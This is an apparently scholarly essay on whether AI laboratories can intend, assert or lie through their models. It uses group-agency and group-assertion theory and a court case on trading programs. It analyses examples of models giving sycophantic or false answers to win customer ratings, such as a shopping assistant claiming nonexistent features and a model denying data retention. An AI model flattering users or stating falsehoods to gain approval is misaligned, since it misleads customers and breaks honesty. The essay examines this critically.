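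## Can a laboratory intend what none of its staff intends?

When people say that OpenAI accepted a risk, or that xAI didn't want an instruction in Grok's prompt, they rarely specify which employees they mean. They may be using the company's name as shorthand for what certain managers thought, or they may be treating the company as a single agent with its own beliefs and aims. The difference matters most when different employees know different things. Before the GPT-4o release, for example, the people who discussed its sycophancy may not have been the ones who approved the launch. If such a laboratory is itself an agent, it might intend a misrepresentation that every member of its staff would reject.

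### Three people and three claims

Suppose a laboratory has a new version of its shopping assistant, which customers rate more highly than the old one. Three people decide the laboratory's position by majority vote on three claims:

- *p*: the new answers state what the model represents as false
- *q*: the rise in ratings comes from the new answers
- *r*: the laboratory should release the model to gain that rise

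A accepts *p* and *q*. She thinks the assistant earns its better ratings with false answers, so she votes against the release. B accepts *p* and *r*. She agrees that the answers are false and is willing to put up with them, but she thinks customers like the new version because it replies faster. C accepts *q* and *r*. She thinks customers like the new answers, but she distrusts the probe that marked them as false.

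Now someone asks them a fourth question, whether the laboratory should use answers that the model represents as false to gain higher ratings. All three say no. A objects to doing so, B doesn't think the higher ratings come from those answers, and C doesn't think the model gives any such answers.

| | *p*: answers conflict with the model's representation | *q*: rise comes from the answers | *r*: release to gain the rise | Gain ratings by means of false answers? |
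|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each claim passes by two votes to one. Together the claims have the form of a plan that uses misrepresentation as a means, though none of the three people has that plan. The laboratory is releasing the model to raise ratings, and it holds that the rise comes from the new answers and that those answers conflict with what the model represents.

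*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes the same pattern in a workplace. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. Each will agree if and only if they believe that the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition. If they vote directly on the sacrifice, they reject it. If a chairperson instead takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the company makes a sacrifice that none of its members wanted.

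This problem first came up in courts where several judges vote. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), the legal scholars who identified it, point out that in such cases a group can rationally order its reasons by voting on them, or its conclusions by voting on those, but can't do both.

A larger group can adopt a set of claims that no member fully accepts, even when its members disagree much less. If ten people vote on ten claims and each rejects a different one, every claim passes nine to one, but nobody accepts all ten.

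### Building the intention from the members

On Michael Bratman's theory, the three votes don't give the laboratory an intention to misrepresent. As Pettit summarises it, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends this because they both do, and all of this is out in the open between them. For a laboratory to share an intention to misrepresent, the people involved would each have to intend that together they get customers to believe false claims, and know this about one another. Three salespeople who agree to lie to customers about a television's resolution meet this standard, but B and C share at most an intention to release the model.

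In later work Bratman allowed that an institution's intention can come from rules of procedure that its members accept, even if they don't all share the intention. That makes it easier for a laboratory to have intentions, but the procedure still has to produce the intention in question, and here it produced only a decision to release a model.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig also builds group intention from individuals, and he thinks that groups are never agents themselves. When four people carry a piano downstairs, the event has four agents, and the group isn't a fifth. Each person intends to contribute to moving the piano under a plan they share. Companies are more complicated because they have rules and official roles, but in his view what a company does is still what people do in those roles. A laboratory could therefore intend to mislead customers only if some of its staff intended to contribute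 to a shared plan for doing so, though they wouldn't all have to know its details. One might choose which features to lie about while another adjusted the reward. The three voters have no such plan.

Margaret Gilbert's theory allows a group's beliefs and intentions to differ more from those of its members. She holds that a group believes or intends something when its members are jointly committed to acting together, as far as they can, like one person who believes or intends it. People make such a commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it. Afterwards none of them can cancel it alone, and anyone who acts against it gives the others grounds for complaint. For example, a poetry group can settle on a reading of a poem that no member personally finds convincing, and a member who then contradicts it without warning will surprise the others.

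On this view, a laboratory could intend a misrepresentation that everyone there privately dislikes. At a meeting about the shopping assistant's false claims, each person might assume that the others want to keep them and say "fine by me". They would then have openly committed themselves to a policy that none of them favours, and would probably form their own intentions to carry it out only afterwards. In a large laboratory, most of the staff might be committed only to accepting whatever the release committee decides, and the committee's policy could then be the laboratory's even if the others never heard of it. But somebody still has to adopt the policy openly. A, B and C committed the laboratory to three separate claims, but nobody had adopted the combination, and all three rejected it when someone asked about it.

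### When a decision counts as the company's

Peter French, who made the best-known early case for corporate intentions, started from a company's rules rather than its members' attitudes. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart that shows who can decide what and a set of rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. These rules cover both procedure and company policy. When the right people follow the procedure and their decision carries out the policy, the company acts intentionally, whatever their private reasons. For example, a company can merge in order to grow even if a director voted for the merger to please his father-in-law.

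To intend a misrepresentation, a laboratory would therefore need to have made the release decision through its proper channel, and to have a policy that treats winning approval with false answers as a reason to release a model. An employee who adds an instruction to a chatbot's prompt without approval fails the first condition. xAI essentially gave this defence when Grok misbehaved. The three voters meet the first condition if the laboratory authorised them to decide. The second is doubtful, because one release decision that happens to benefit from false answers is weak evidence of such a policy, and many laboratories have written policies against deceiving users.

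A written policy can't settle what a laboratory intends. John Danley, one of French's critics, pointed out that if a company's charter and rules define what it does, it could never act illegally. By the same reasoning, a laboratory with a published rule against deception could never intend to deceive anyone. One natural reply is that the real policy is the one managers apply when they choose between models. But Danley also objected that if the decision structure is just however people in the company make decisions, it no longer separates the company's decisions from those that employees make on their own account.

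There may be no clean rule for deciding what a laboratory intends, but a pattern of decisions would help show it. If a laboratory has three times chosen a model that it knew was rated higher but was less honest than the alternative, those choices are better evidence of its policy than the document on its website.

### Does the laboratory intend the means?

Pettit and Christian List's theory gives the most support to the view that the laboratory can have an intention that none of its staff has. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The agent has states that represent how things are, it has states that set goals, and it can act on its environment on the basis of both. In the example, the majority views on *p* and *q* look like representations, the decision on *r* sets a goal, and the release is an action. But it is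 unclear whether the laboratory released the model on the basis of *p* and *q*, as the third condition requires.

Suppose the three people voted on *p* in March, on *q* in April and on *r* in May, and nobody looked at the earlier results in May. The release would have gone ahead in the same way if they had rejected *p*. Since the vote on *p* didn't affect what the laboratory did, it is doubtful that the laboratory believed *p*. Even someone who does hold two beliefs can act without combining them. A tourist who knows that a museum closes on Mondays and that tomorrow is Monday may still plan to visit it tomorrow, without planning to visit a closed museum.

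Even if the laboratory holds all three views at once, it still may not intend the false answers, because wanting an end and believing that something is a means to it does not entail intending the means. A man can want a promotion and believe that flattering his boss would get it, without intending to flatter her. The laboratory has gone further than this man, because it has decided to release the model and believes that the release will work through the false answers, but that still might not be enough. A runner may know that training strengthens his muscles by first damaging them slightly. He intends to train and to get stronger, but it would be odd to say that he intends the damage, because he doesn't look for ways to cause it or check that it has happened.

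By the same test, a laboratory that intended the false answers would work to keep them. The three votes don't require it to. B would be willing to remove the false answers, since she thinks customers are paying for speed, and C would remove any that she came to believe were false. A laboratory whose majority always consists of people like these won't protect the false answers.

A laboratory can arguably deceive its customers without intending the falsity, as long as it intends them to believe an answer that it knows is false. On this view the case against the laboratory is much stronger, but it depends entirely on what the laboratory knows. A majority for *p* is not yet knowledge that the laboratory uses, for the reason already given. Also, *p* is about what the model represents, so a laboratory could accept *p* and still believe that the answers are true if it thinks the model is misreading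 the product tables.

### What a review would have to do

Pettit holds that a group is an intentional subject only if it keeps its attitudes in reasonable order over time. It must tend to give up a belief when it meets evidence against it. If it wants a result, believes that a certain action would bring it about and sees nothing else against that action, it "must tend to" take it. An agent can fall short of this standard now and then, and can usually meet it in more than one way. A laboratory that holds *p*, *q* and *r* could accept that it is using false answers, call off the release, or change its mind about *p* or *q*.

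Pettit's example is a political party that decides by majority vote. In March it promises not to raise taxes, in June it promises to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide on its other spending. Even if each member votes consistently, the September majority may favour more spending, which the party couldn't pay for without breaking its promise on taxes. A party that did this regularly would be ridiculed, so it has to let its earlier decisions limit later ones, even when most of its members would now vote differently. Pettit calls this collectivising reason, and he thinks any group with a lasting purpose is under enormous pressure to do it.

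A laboratory is probably under less pressure than a political party to be consistent. A party's promises are public, so its opponents will point out any conflict between them. A laboratory's findings about its own model may be in internal documents that only a few people have read, and outsiders can't point out a conflict between documents they haven't seen.

A suitable review procedure would supply the missing pressure. Before each release, a board with the power to stop it would collect the laboratory's accepted findings about whether the answers match the model's representations and where the ratings came from. It would compare these with the stated reason for the release and ask the fourth question, whether the laboratory is gaining ratings by means of answers that the model represents as false. The board would then have to give an answer that fits the findings, or change something. If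 it doubted *q*, it could test B's theory by giving some customers the old answers at the new speed. If it doubted *p*, it could try a better probe. It couldn't drop a finding merely for being inconvenient, because a group that never lets its past judgments bind it isn't reasoning as a group. The board's answer would also have to govern later decisions about the model, such as whether to install a filter that blocks false claims.

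If the board kept all three claims and went ahead, the laboratory would have adopted misrepresentation as a means. It might then reject the filter for lowering the ratings the laboratory was relying on, and its sales forecasts might assume that customers will keep believing the false claims. This is how an agent that intends the false claims behaves, even though A, B and C each voted against using them.

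But the staff could hardly remain as innocent as before. B may still think the ratings come from speed, but after the review she knows that her laboratory's official plan depends on false answers, and she is helping to carry it out. She is like a barrister who argues a case she doesn't believe. So a laboratory can perhaps intend a misrepresentation that nobody on its staff favours, but it is much less plausible that it could intend one that nobody there knows about, because somebody usually has to bring the findings together before the laboratory can act on them.

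A laboratory's software might collect the findings, draw the conclusion and adjust the release plan without anyone reading the result. Philosophers have begun to discuss groups made up of humans and AI systems. The programme of the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group agent could be blameworthy.

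A careful laboratory that compares its findings can come to intend a misrepresentation, while a disorganised one may never form that intention, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to hold laboratories to account by proving intent. The lack of intention doesn't make the disorganised laboratory blameless. List describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have filled the gap. The company's failing was sloppiness, which requires no intention to harm anyone.

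### Is it only shorthand?

Many philosophers and lawyers have thought that organisations don't have minds. John Austin, a nineteenth-century legal theorist whom Pettit quotes, held that a group counts as a subject "only by figment, and for the sake of brevity of discussion". In the 1970s Anthony Quinton argued that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphorical, indirect way of talking about its members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are.

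On Quinton's view, "the laboratory accepts *p*" means that most of the three people accept it, and likewise for *q* and *r*. Most people in a village may own a dog, and most may own a cat, without most of them owning both. Anyone who says the laboratory plans to use misrepresentation has therefore mistakenly joined three summaries as if they described one mind. This seems right about the votes themselves, particularly if nobody ever compared them. Experimental participants tend to say that a board acts intentionally, but this doesn't count for much against Quinton's view, since they may also be using "the board" as shorthand for most of its members.

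Quinton's view is less convincing once there has been a review. All three people still say no to the fourth question, so his view implies that the laboratory rejects using false answers. But the laboratory has adopted them as its means and is turning down proposals to remove them. List mentions formal results that generalise this point. If a group is to be rational, its view on a question can't always depend only on its members' views on that question, and may have to depend on their views on other questions too. The group's views still depend entirely on its members and its rules, so accepting group agents doesn't require believing in an extra mind separate from the staff.

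A sceptic like Ludwig can accept all of this and still say that the people and their rules explain everything the laboratory does. List replies that social scientists can't make sense of how firms and states behave without treating them as agents, and that when we can't explain a thing's behaviour without supposing it has some property, we have some reason to think it does. He compares this to gravity, which we accept because physics needs it. The justification is provisional, and it applies only to groups that are organised in the right way. Pedestrians on the same street don't form an agent, and neither do striking workers, even though the workers coordinate.

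Whether we need to treat a laboratory as an agent depends on what we are trying to explain. For the GPT-4o release, the most useful facts are who had noticed the flattery, whom they told and who approved the launch, and calling OpenAI an agent adds little to them. Calling a laboratory an agent would add more if it replaced its whole release committee every two years and each new committee still preferred ratings to accuracy. A list of names would then leave out what the committees had in common. A sceptic could still explain that by incentives and written rules, but describing the laboratory as wanting high ratings would at least be a good way to predict its next decision.

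Pettit also gives a functionalist reply, that anything organised to work as a mind does really has beliefs and intentions. He answers several objections that a group might work this way without really having them. Nothing about brain cells seems inherently mental, so he does not think a mind must be made of inherently mental material. A group forms its judgments internally, through its members' votes, so its behaviour comes from its own organisation and not from remote control. Its judgments get their meaning from the words its members use to state them, so it does not need a history of selection or learning to give its states definite meanings.

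He concedes that groups are unusual subjects. They have no eyes or memories of their own, they accept or reject claims instead of holding them with degrees of confidence, and they usually have views only on matters connected with their purpose. A laboratory that had views only about ratings and release dates would still count as a subject.

### The same test for the model

These arguments don't mention consciousness or biology, so someone who accepts them for the laboratory can't rule out the model as an agent for lacking either. List embraces this result and suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social hardware as robots run on electronic hardware and we run on biological hardware. He also argues that a machine can be an agent even though humans designed it. Parents play a large part in making their children who they are, but an adult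 child is a separate agent, and we don't normally hold the parents responsible for what she does.

In the 1980s, the business ethicist Patricia Werhane imagined a company called Robotron. It has all the decision structure that French's theory requires, but only robots and computers operate it. She used the example to argue that having intentions isn't enough to make a corporation a moral person. It also makes it harder to justify attributing intentions to the laboratory but not to its models. Suppose we replace A, B and C, one at a time, with programs that would cast the same votes for the same reasons. If the laboratory's intention depended only on how the laboratory was organised, the intention would survive every replacement, and a computer system would end up having it.

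A laboratory's intention to misrepresent something is a weak reason to conclude that its model had no such intention, because two agents can intend the same thing, as a manager and a salesman do when they agree to mislead a customer. If the functional test of intention is the right one, we have to apply it to both the laboratory and the model, and finding an intention in the laboratory is not evidence for or against one in the model.

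The same test may give a different result for the shopping assistant. It carries information about the product table, which looks like a representation, and it produces answers, which look like actions. Reward training has also given it a tendency to please customers, but a tendency to say "yes" is not yet a goal of winning approval. Suppose a customer says that she will read the specifications on the box before she rates the conversation. An assistant pursuing her approval would have a reason to stop claiming 8K, whereas one with a fixed habit would go on claiming it. Liang and colleagues' experiment with later ratings doesn't settle which kind the shopping assistant is, because they retrained it on those ratings. Their result shows what training selects, but it doesn't show whether a trained model can adjust its means to a goal within a conversation.

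Pettit's requirement that an agent keep its attitudes in order over time may be harder for the assistant to meet. A laboratory can look up what it decided in March. If the assistant starts each conversation afresh and contradicts what it told the previous customer, nothing obliges it to resolve the conflict. But the laboratory that never compared its three votes didn't resolve its conflict either. A standard strict enough to exclude the assistant would probably exclude that laboratory, and it would exclude many others too.

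Responsibility could be a reason to treat the laboratory and the model differently. List separates intentional agency from moral agency, which requires the ability to judge whether one's choices are right and to respond to that judgment. A company with a compliance department and an ethics committee may have this ability, and he thinks that AI systems don't yet. He proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous. It adds that transferring responsibility plausibly fills the gap in responsibility only where we have independent grounds for holding a group responsible. Either way, the laboratory may be the better candidate for blame,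 but that doesn't show that only the laboratory has an intention, because on List's account an agent can have intentions without being a moral agent.

List mentions a more promising difference in a footnote. Human beings make up a group agent, but they usually only design and switch on an AI system. One could therefore say that the laboratory really intends things because it consists of people who understand what they are voting for, while nobody inside the model understands anything. This would exclude both the model and Robotron. But it means giving up the purely functional argument, and the more the laboratory's intention depends on what its members understand and want, the harder it is to see how it could intend something that all of them voted against.

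## Does a laboratory speak through its model?

Suppose a politician gives a false story to a journalist, who prints it in good faith. The politician intended readers to see a false statement, but the journalist made the statement. Similarly, a laboratory might intend its shopping assistant to say that a 4K television has 8K resolution without itself making that claim to customers. Conversely, a lawyer who misreads her notes in court can commit a company to a claim that nobody in the company meant to make.

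Who makes the statement matters because lying, unlike deceiving, requires the liar to state something. It also affects whom a misled customer can ask for reasons or an apology.

### Speaking for a group

Jennifer Lackey's *Group Assertion* (2017) distinguishes two ways a group can make a statement. Its members can make one jointly, as when stranded tourists work together to spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. Far more often, a group speaks through a spokesperson, who must reasonably intend to convey the claim by what she says or writes, have authority to speak for the group on that subject, and be using that authority when she speaks. If a tobacco company's spokesman admits to his wife on holiday that the company ignored evidence, he is not using his authority to speak for the company, so the company has admitted nothing.

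Kirk Ludwig compares a spokesperson's authority to the value of money, which exists only because people accept it. On his view, both the group and its audience have to accept her. Lackey disagrees. She imagines a police chief in a very sexist town who appoints a woman to speak about a murder investigation. The residents won't listen to her and the other officers object, but if the rules let the chief choose, she speaks for the department. Authority can also come from a contract, from inheritance or from a lack of objections. When a protester first tells reporters what the crowd thinks, she is only giving her own opinion of it. If she does this every day and nobody objects, she comes to speak for the crowd.

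Spokespeople also improvise. In one of Lackey's examples, Philip Morris tells its spokesman that smoking is safe, no matter what. When a reporter asks about a disease that nobody at the company has heard of, he replies that smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey holds that the company has now asserted this. On her account, a company also asserts what an incompetent or careless spokesperson says in its name, even if every member protests afterwards, so it has to retract the statement rather than disown it. It can disown what a "rogue" spokesperson says, because it never asserted it. A rogue is one who strays outside her subject or isn't trying to represent the company.

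Much of this fits a chatbot. Nobody at the laboratory has heard of this customer's microwave, just as nobody at Philip Morris had heard of the disease. The main obstacle is the missing intention, since a spokesperson has to *intend* to convey the claim. In a footnote, Lackey considers a committee whose three members each upload one claim to an automated system, which combines them and publishes a conclusion as the committee's view. She denies that the committee has asserted the conclusion, because nobody intends to convey it. People who read it learn from the system, not from the committee. She adds that if the committee had asserted the conclusion, its members could learn something new from their own assertion. This second argument seems weak, since a client can learn some law by listening to her lawyer speak for her.

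Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, argue that a speech act (an act such as asserting or promising) requires only an objective, which a machine could have without being conscious. The machine would need internal representations of how the world is to be changed, and enough complexity to draw inferences from them. It could then perform speech acts as a proxy for its creators. But even if the shopping assistant has an objective of pleasing customers, that isn't an objective of speaking for the company. This is a problem because, as Philip Nickel points out in a remark Green and Michel cite, we normally expect a proxy to be able to represent what the principal (the party behind the statement) wants to say, since otherwise the principal might as well use a recording.

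### Misleading, advising and lying

Marsili, in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, thinks Lackey's account has a more basic fault because it counts anything a spokesperson intends to convey as an assertion. He imagines a company that discovers its new e-cigarette can explode, hides the problem, and tells its marketing staff to claim only that the smoke is safe, which is true. The advertisements are meant to convey that the e-cigarette is safe, so on Lackey's account the company has asserted that it is. Since the company believes this is false, the account implies that it lied, when it misled people without lying.

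Lackey's account also fails to separate assertions from other speech acts. In another of Marsili's examples, a cosmetics company's conditioner label *advises* customers to use its own shampoo too, though the company knows there is no benefit. The label asserts nothing, but it conveys that the two products work better together, and Lackey's account again counts that as an assertion. The shopping assistant raises the same issue when it says that a vacuum cleaner "may" have the right filter. Marsili does grant that people can testify to something by implying it, and Lackey first worked out her wording for testimony. Anyone who accuses a laboratory of lying needs the narrower notion of assertion, though a customer who only wants to know who misled her may not.

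Marsili bases his alternative on commitment. A group asserts something through a spokesperson if she explicitly says it, presents it as true and commits the group to its truth, and if she has and is using the authority to do so. This commitment means that the group has to give reasons for the claim if someone challenges it, and is open to criticism or other sanctions if the claim turns out to be false. His definition doesn't mention an intention to convey anything, so a chatbot could perhaps satisfy it. The main question is then whether the company has given its chatbot the authority to make such commitments on its behalf.

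*Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) quotes Lackey's definition of a group lie. A group lies to someone when it states that *p* to them, believes that *p* is false, and in stating *p* intends to be deceptive about whether *p*. Being deceptive includes concealing information as well as causing a false belief.

Marsili drops the third condition. He imagines that Volkswagen keeps denying its board's part in cheating emissions tests after conclusive proof emerges, because a legal loophole protects the board as long as the company never admits it. Nobody expects the denial to convince anyone, but it still seems to be a lie. He also relaxes the second condition, so that a group can lie if it thinks the claim is more likely to be false than true. Dropping the third condition would matter for the Chinese models that give an official line mainly to satisfy a regulator. If the developers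 speak through these models and believe the line to be false, they are lying by Marsili's definition, even if they don't want any user to believe it. Lackey's definition also requires that they mean to mislead users or hide something from them.

### A refund, a café and a privacy question

Suppose an airline's chatbot, which runs on a laboratory's model, tells a customer that she can claim a refund up to a month after her flight. The airline's rule is that she must claim before she flies. The staff who set the rule know it, so the airline has a view on the matter. The airline also put the chatbot on its site to answer such questions, which makes the chatbot's authority to speak for the airline fairly clear. On Marsili's account, the airline has therefore probably asserted the false rule. On Lackey's account, it has done so only if the chatbot can intend to convey things, in which case the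 chatbot is a careless spokesperson.

By Marsili's definition, which drops the third condition, the airline has lied, because it asserted something it believes to be false. But nobody at the airline knew about the statement, and we wouldn't call the airline a liar if a confused clerk had said the same thing. A person who asserts what she believes to be false usually knows she is doing it, but in a company, the pricing department may hold the belief while the help desk makes the statement. So Marsili's definition seems to need something to replace the intention he dropped, perhaps a requirement that someone responsible for the statement knows it conflicts with what the company believes.

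The laboratory that built the model has no view on this airline's refunds. Hormio holds that a group believes something only if enough of the members who deal with such matters believe it in their roles, and the matter falls within the group's remit. Her example is a stationery manufacturer whose staff all admire the same screenwriter. The company itself has no opinion about screenwriting. Likewise, a few engineers may happen to know the airline's rule, but the laboratory can't lie about it. (Courts have had to rule on statements of this kind, but their question was who must pay.)

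The second output is ChatGPT's reply that the "soggy cereal cafe" "has potential". OpenAI had no view on this café. Hormio allows that a group can believe something its members have never discussed, and the staff would probably all have called the café a bad plan if asked. Offering a product that gives advice on everything might make every topic OpenAI's concern and give it a duty to be careful about cafés, but it wouldn't give it a belief about this one. "Has potential" also commits the speaker to very little.

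A laboratory can have beliefs about how often its assistant praises bad plans. If it knows that the praise is mostly undeserved and advertises the assistant as an honest critic, the advertisement is a lie. The laboratory told that lie through a human copywriter, so we can attribute it to the laboratory without a theory of chatbot speech.

For the third output, suppose a user asks a model whether the laboratory that made it keeps deleted conversations. The model answers no, but the laboratory does keep them. The laboratory has a definite view on this, and the matter is well within its remit. If its staff trained the model to give this answer so that users wouldn't worry, the laboratory has lied by Lackey's three conditions, provided that the model speaks for it. If the model made the answer up, the laboratory has the same belief but no intention to deceive.

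This model's authority is less clear than that of the airline's chatbot, because a laboratory usually has a press office and may never have appointed its model to speak about company policy. But the model could acquire authority as the protester did. If the laboratory knows that thousands of people ask the model about privacy every day and does nothing to stop it answering, the laboratory cannot easily say that the model was speaking only for itself. Such authority is more plausible for routine matters such as prices and privacy than for the model's opinion of the chief executive.

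### What a warning does

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. This seems to work like a preface in which an author says her book is bound to contain errors. She still asserts each sentence of the book, and a reader who finds a false one can fairly complain. The notice gives users a reason to check what they read, and so may reduce the blame for an honest error. But it doesn't withdraw the commitment to any particular claim, the way "I think it's a month, but I'm not sure" would.

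How much it helps depends on the output. It helps most with the café, since the user can judge the plan for himself and the commitment was weak. It helps the airline less, because the customer was already checking the rule with the company that made it. It helps least with the privacy question, since the laboratory knows the answer and could correct the model. It doesn't protect a laboratory that deliberately trained its model to give the false answer, because that answer isn't a mistake.

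The airline could instead write that its chatbot has no authority to state the rules. That would prevent the commitment if the airline really withheld the authority. But for Lackey, authority depends on the actual facts, and if the airline sends every refund question to the chatbot, its practice conflicts with its disclaimer. She discusses a country whose laws let the queen speak for the nation, although everyone has always taken the king to do so. Both have some authority, and she thinks they have to resolve the conflict before anyone can tell who the final spokesperson is. An airline that created such a conflict has weak grounds for insisting on the interpretation that favours it.

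Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks warnings can do more. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa, whose manual says it is still learning and that customers have to keep it for a year. If a customer orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if the assistant wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at six, Löhr thinks she can't reasonably blame Amazon, because it sold her a machine that learns and can't control what the machine says. He would consider the product defective only if the errors continued for months. He concludes that the company's commitments and the chatbot's can differ, so the chatbot can't just be the company's proxy.

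This argument relies heavily on the assistant continuing to learn in the customer's home. A laboratory that fixes its model's weights before release can measure how often the model gets things wrong. It still can't predict each sentence, but a client can't predict everything a sloppy lawyer will say either, and on Lackey's account the lawyer's statements are still the client's. Löhr is more convincing about subject matter. Amazon invites customers to buy chocolate from it through the assistant, but it has never claimed to know whether the sun is shining on a particular street.

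A notice is also a statement the company makes directly. "Can make mistakes" suggests that the errors are occasional and don't favour anyone. If a laboratory knows that its shopping assistant invents features mainly when this helps sell a product, the notice is true but misleading.

### Can the model assert anything itself?

The companies would be less important as speakers if the model could make assertions of its own. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current models can't. On their account, an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their purpose is to give true information, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model trained further for correctness may meet the first but fails the second.

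On their view, being open to sanctions requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings might make a model sensitive to their judgments, but losing credibility is not bad for the model. Their example is a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but it has no interests that the criticism could damage, so it still asserts nothing.

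A dying man who no longer cares about his reputation can still lie, so the third part may look too strict. But he still has interests, even if credibility no longer serves them, while the thermometer never had any. Reward training also creates a problem with the first requirement. If it gave the shopping assistant's answers the function of pleasing people, the assistant would be a worse candidate for assertion than a model trained for correctness.

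A company does have something to lose when customers stop believing it. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, so in their view a false answer can be somebody's assertion even though the model asserts nothing. But they describe these as assertions on behalf of human agents, and extending the idea to a laboratory requires a theory of group assertion such as Lackey's or Marsili's.

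Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, see a stronger case for the model as a speaker. Informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's purpose. It also seems to use words in different ways, such as to ask questions, tell stories and state facts. Researchers complain when it invents facts but not when it invents a story on request, which makes sense only if it presents some sentences as true. Like people, chatbots often defend their claims, explain their reasons or retract what they said.

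They also take seriously the objections that a chatbot may not understand its sentences and may have no beliefs or intentions. On some theories, an asserter also has to think about what its listener believes, and *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models can't do this because they don't understand causes. Green and Michel's account would avoid some of these objections because it requires objectives rather than conscious intentions, but it still requires the machine to have something like beliefs.

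The proxy view is attractive because it allows a conversation to contain real assertions without requiring the chatbot to have a mind. Nickel's example is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request she makes is her father's. Williams and Bayne reject this view for chatbots, partly because a proxy normally has an obvious principal, as the daughter does, and a chatbot usually doesn't. That is a good objection in the café case, where the principal might be the laboratory, the engineers who chose the reward or nobody. It is weak in the airline case, because the airline's name is at the top of the page. So the proxy view may be right about some chatbots and wrong about others, and the answer could differ for the same model depending on who deploys it and for what.

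They also reject fictionalism, the view that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. Mallory (2023) defends a version in which users can still gain knowledge from the make-believe, much as they do from scientific instruments. Fictionalism might suit someone who chats to a companion app for fun, but it is a strange description of a customer who books a flight because of what the chatbot told her, since she isn't pretending that she can get her money back. Even if she were playing a game, the airline could have set it up to leave her with a false belief about refunds.

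They themselves propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". They base this on how the ability to assert develops, and they treat some chatbots as borderline cases. This avoids a choice between full assertion and mere noise, and it explains why people find the question hard. But it doesn't settle whether anyone stands behind the statement. A toddler who is only beginning to make claims might tell a visitor "Mummy's out" because her mother, who is upstairs, taught her to say it. The mother still deceives the visitor, even though the toddler's assertion is only half-formed.

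### Deceiving without a statement

A laboratory can deceive people through a model without asserting anything, because the traditional definition of deception doesn't require a statement. A butcher who sets his scales to read too high deceives his customers even if he never mentions the weight. A householder who plays a recording of a barking dog can make a burglar believe there is a dog inside without saying so.

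A trained model is more like the scales than like the mother's coaching. The butcher doesn't choose each reading, which also depends on the meat, but he knows that the readings are too high and he needs customers to trust them. A laboratory is in his position if it knows that its assistant claims to have features it lacks, and relies on customers believing those claims to keep the ratings up. It could be deceiving those customers even if it won every argument about proxies and commitment.

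A deceiver can use another person's mistake, as the householder does with the burglar. The customer may be misled only because she takes the assistant's "yes" for somebody's word, which is a mistake about what she is dealing with if nobody has asserted anything. But if the laboratory designed the assistant to talk like a well-informed salesman, it can hardly complain that she treated it as one.

Lying is harder to establish, because it requires the laboratory to have made the statement. The laboratory probably hasn't made most of the statements in a general assistant's answers, unless they concern the laboratory itself or something else on which it has let the model speak for it. The airline, by contrast, plausibly did make the statement about refunds, and may owe the customer an explanation and her money. But if the error was honest, the airline didn't deceive anyone.

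## How have courts decided whose state of mind counts?

When a program makes a contract or a false statement, usually nobody is watching. Some legal claims don't depend on anyone's state of mind, but others require that a person or company knew or intended something, and the court then has to decide whose mind to examine. Courts have recently faced this problem with a trading program and several chatbots, and they have older rules for companies whose knowledge is divided among many employees.

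### The programmer who set the price

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, deals with the question most directly. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there through a program that based its prices on other traders' orders. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed almost all of the program, knew that the program would fail if there were no other orders to work from. He therefore gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, that it sold.

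In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its programs, which lost access to outside prices, and orders on the exchange dwindled. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

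Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 had heard of the trades until they were over. The majority held that when deterministic programs (those that always give the same output for the same input) make a contract, the relevant state of mind is the programmer's. The judges therefore considered whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of the mistake.

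They also counted anything the programmer, or whoever ran the program, learned before the trades took place. Otherwise a trader could discover a mistake, leave his program running to profit from it, and argue that he hadn't known about it when he wrote the code.

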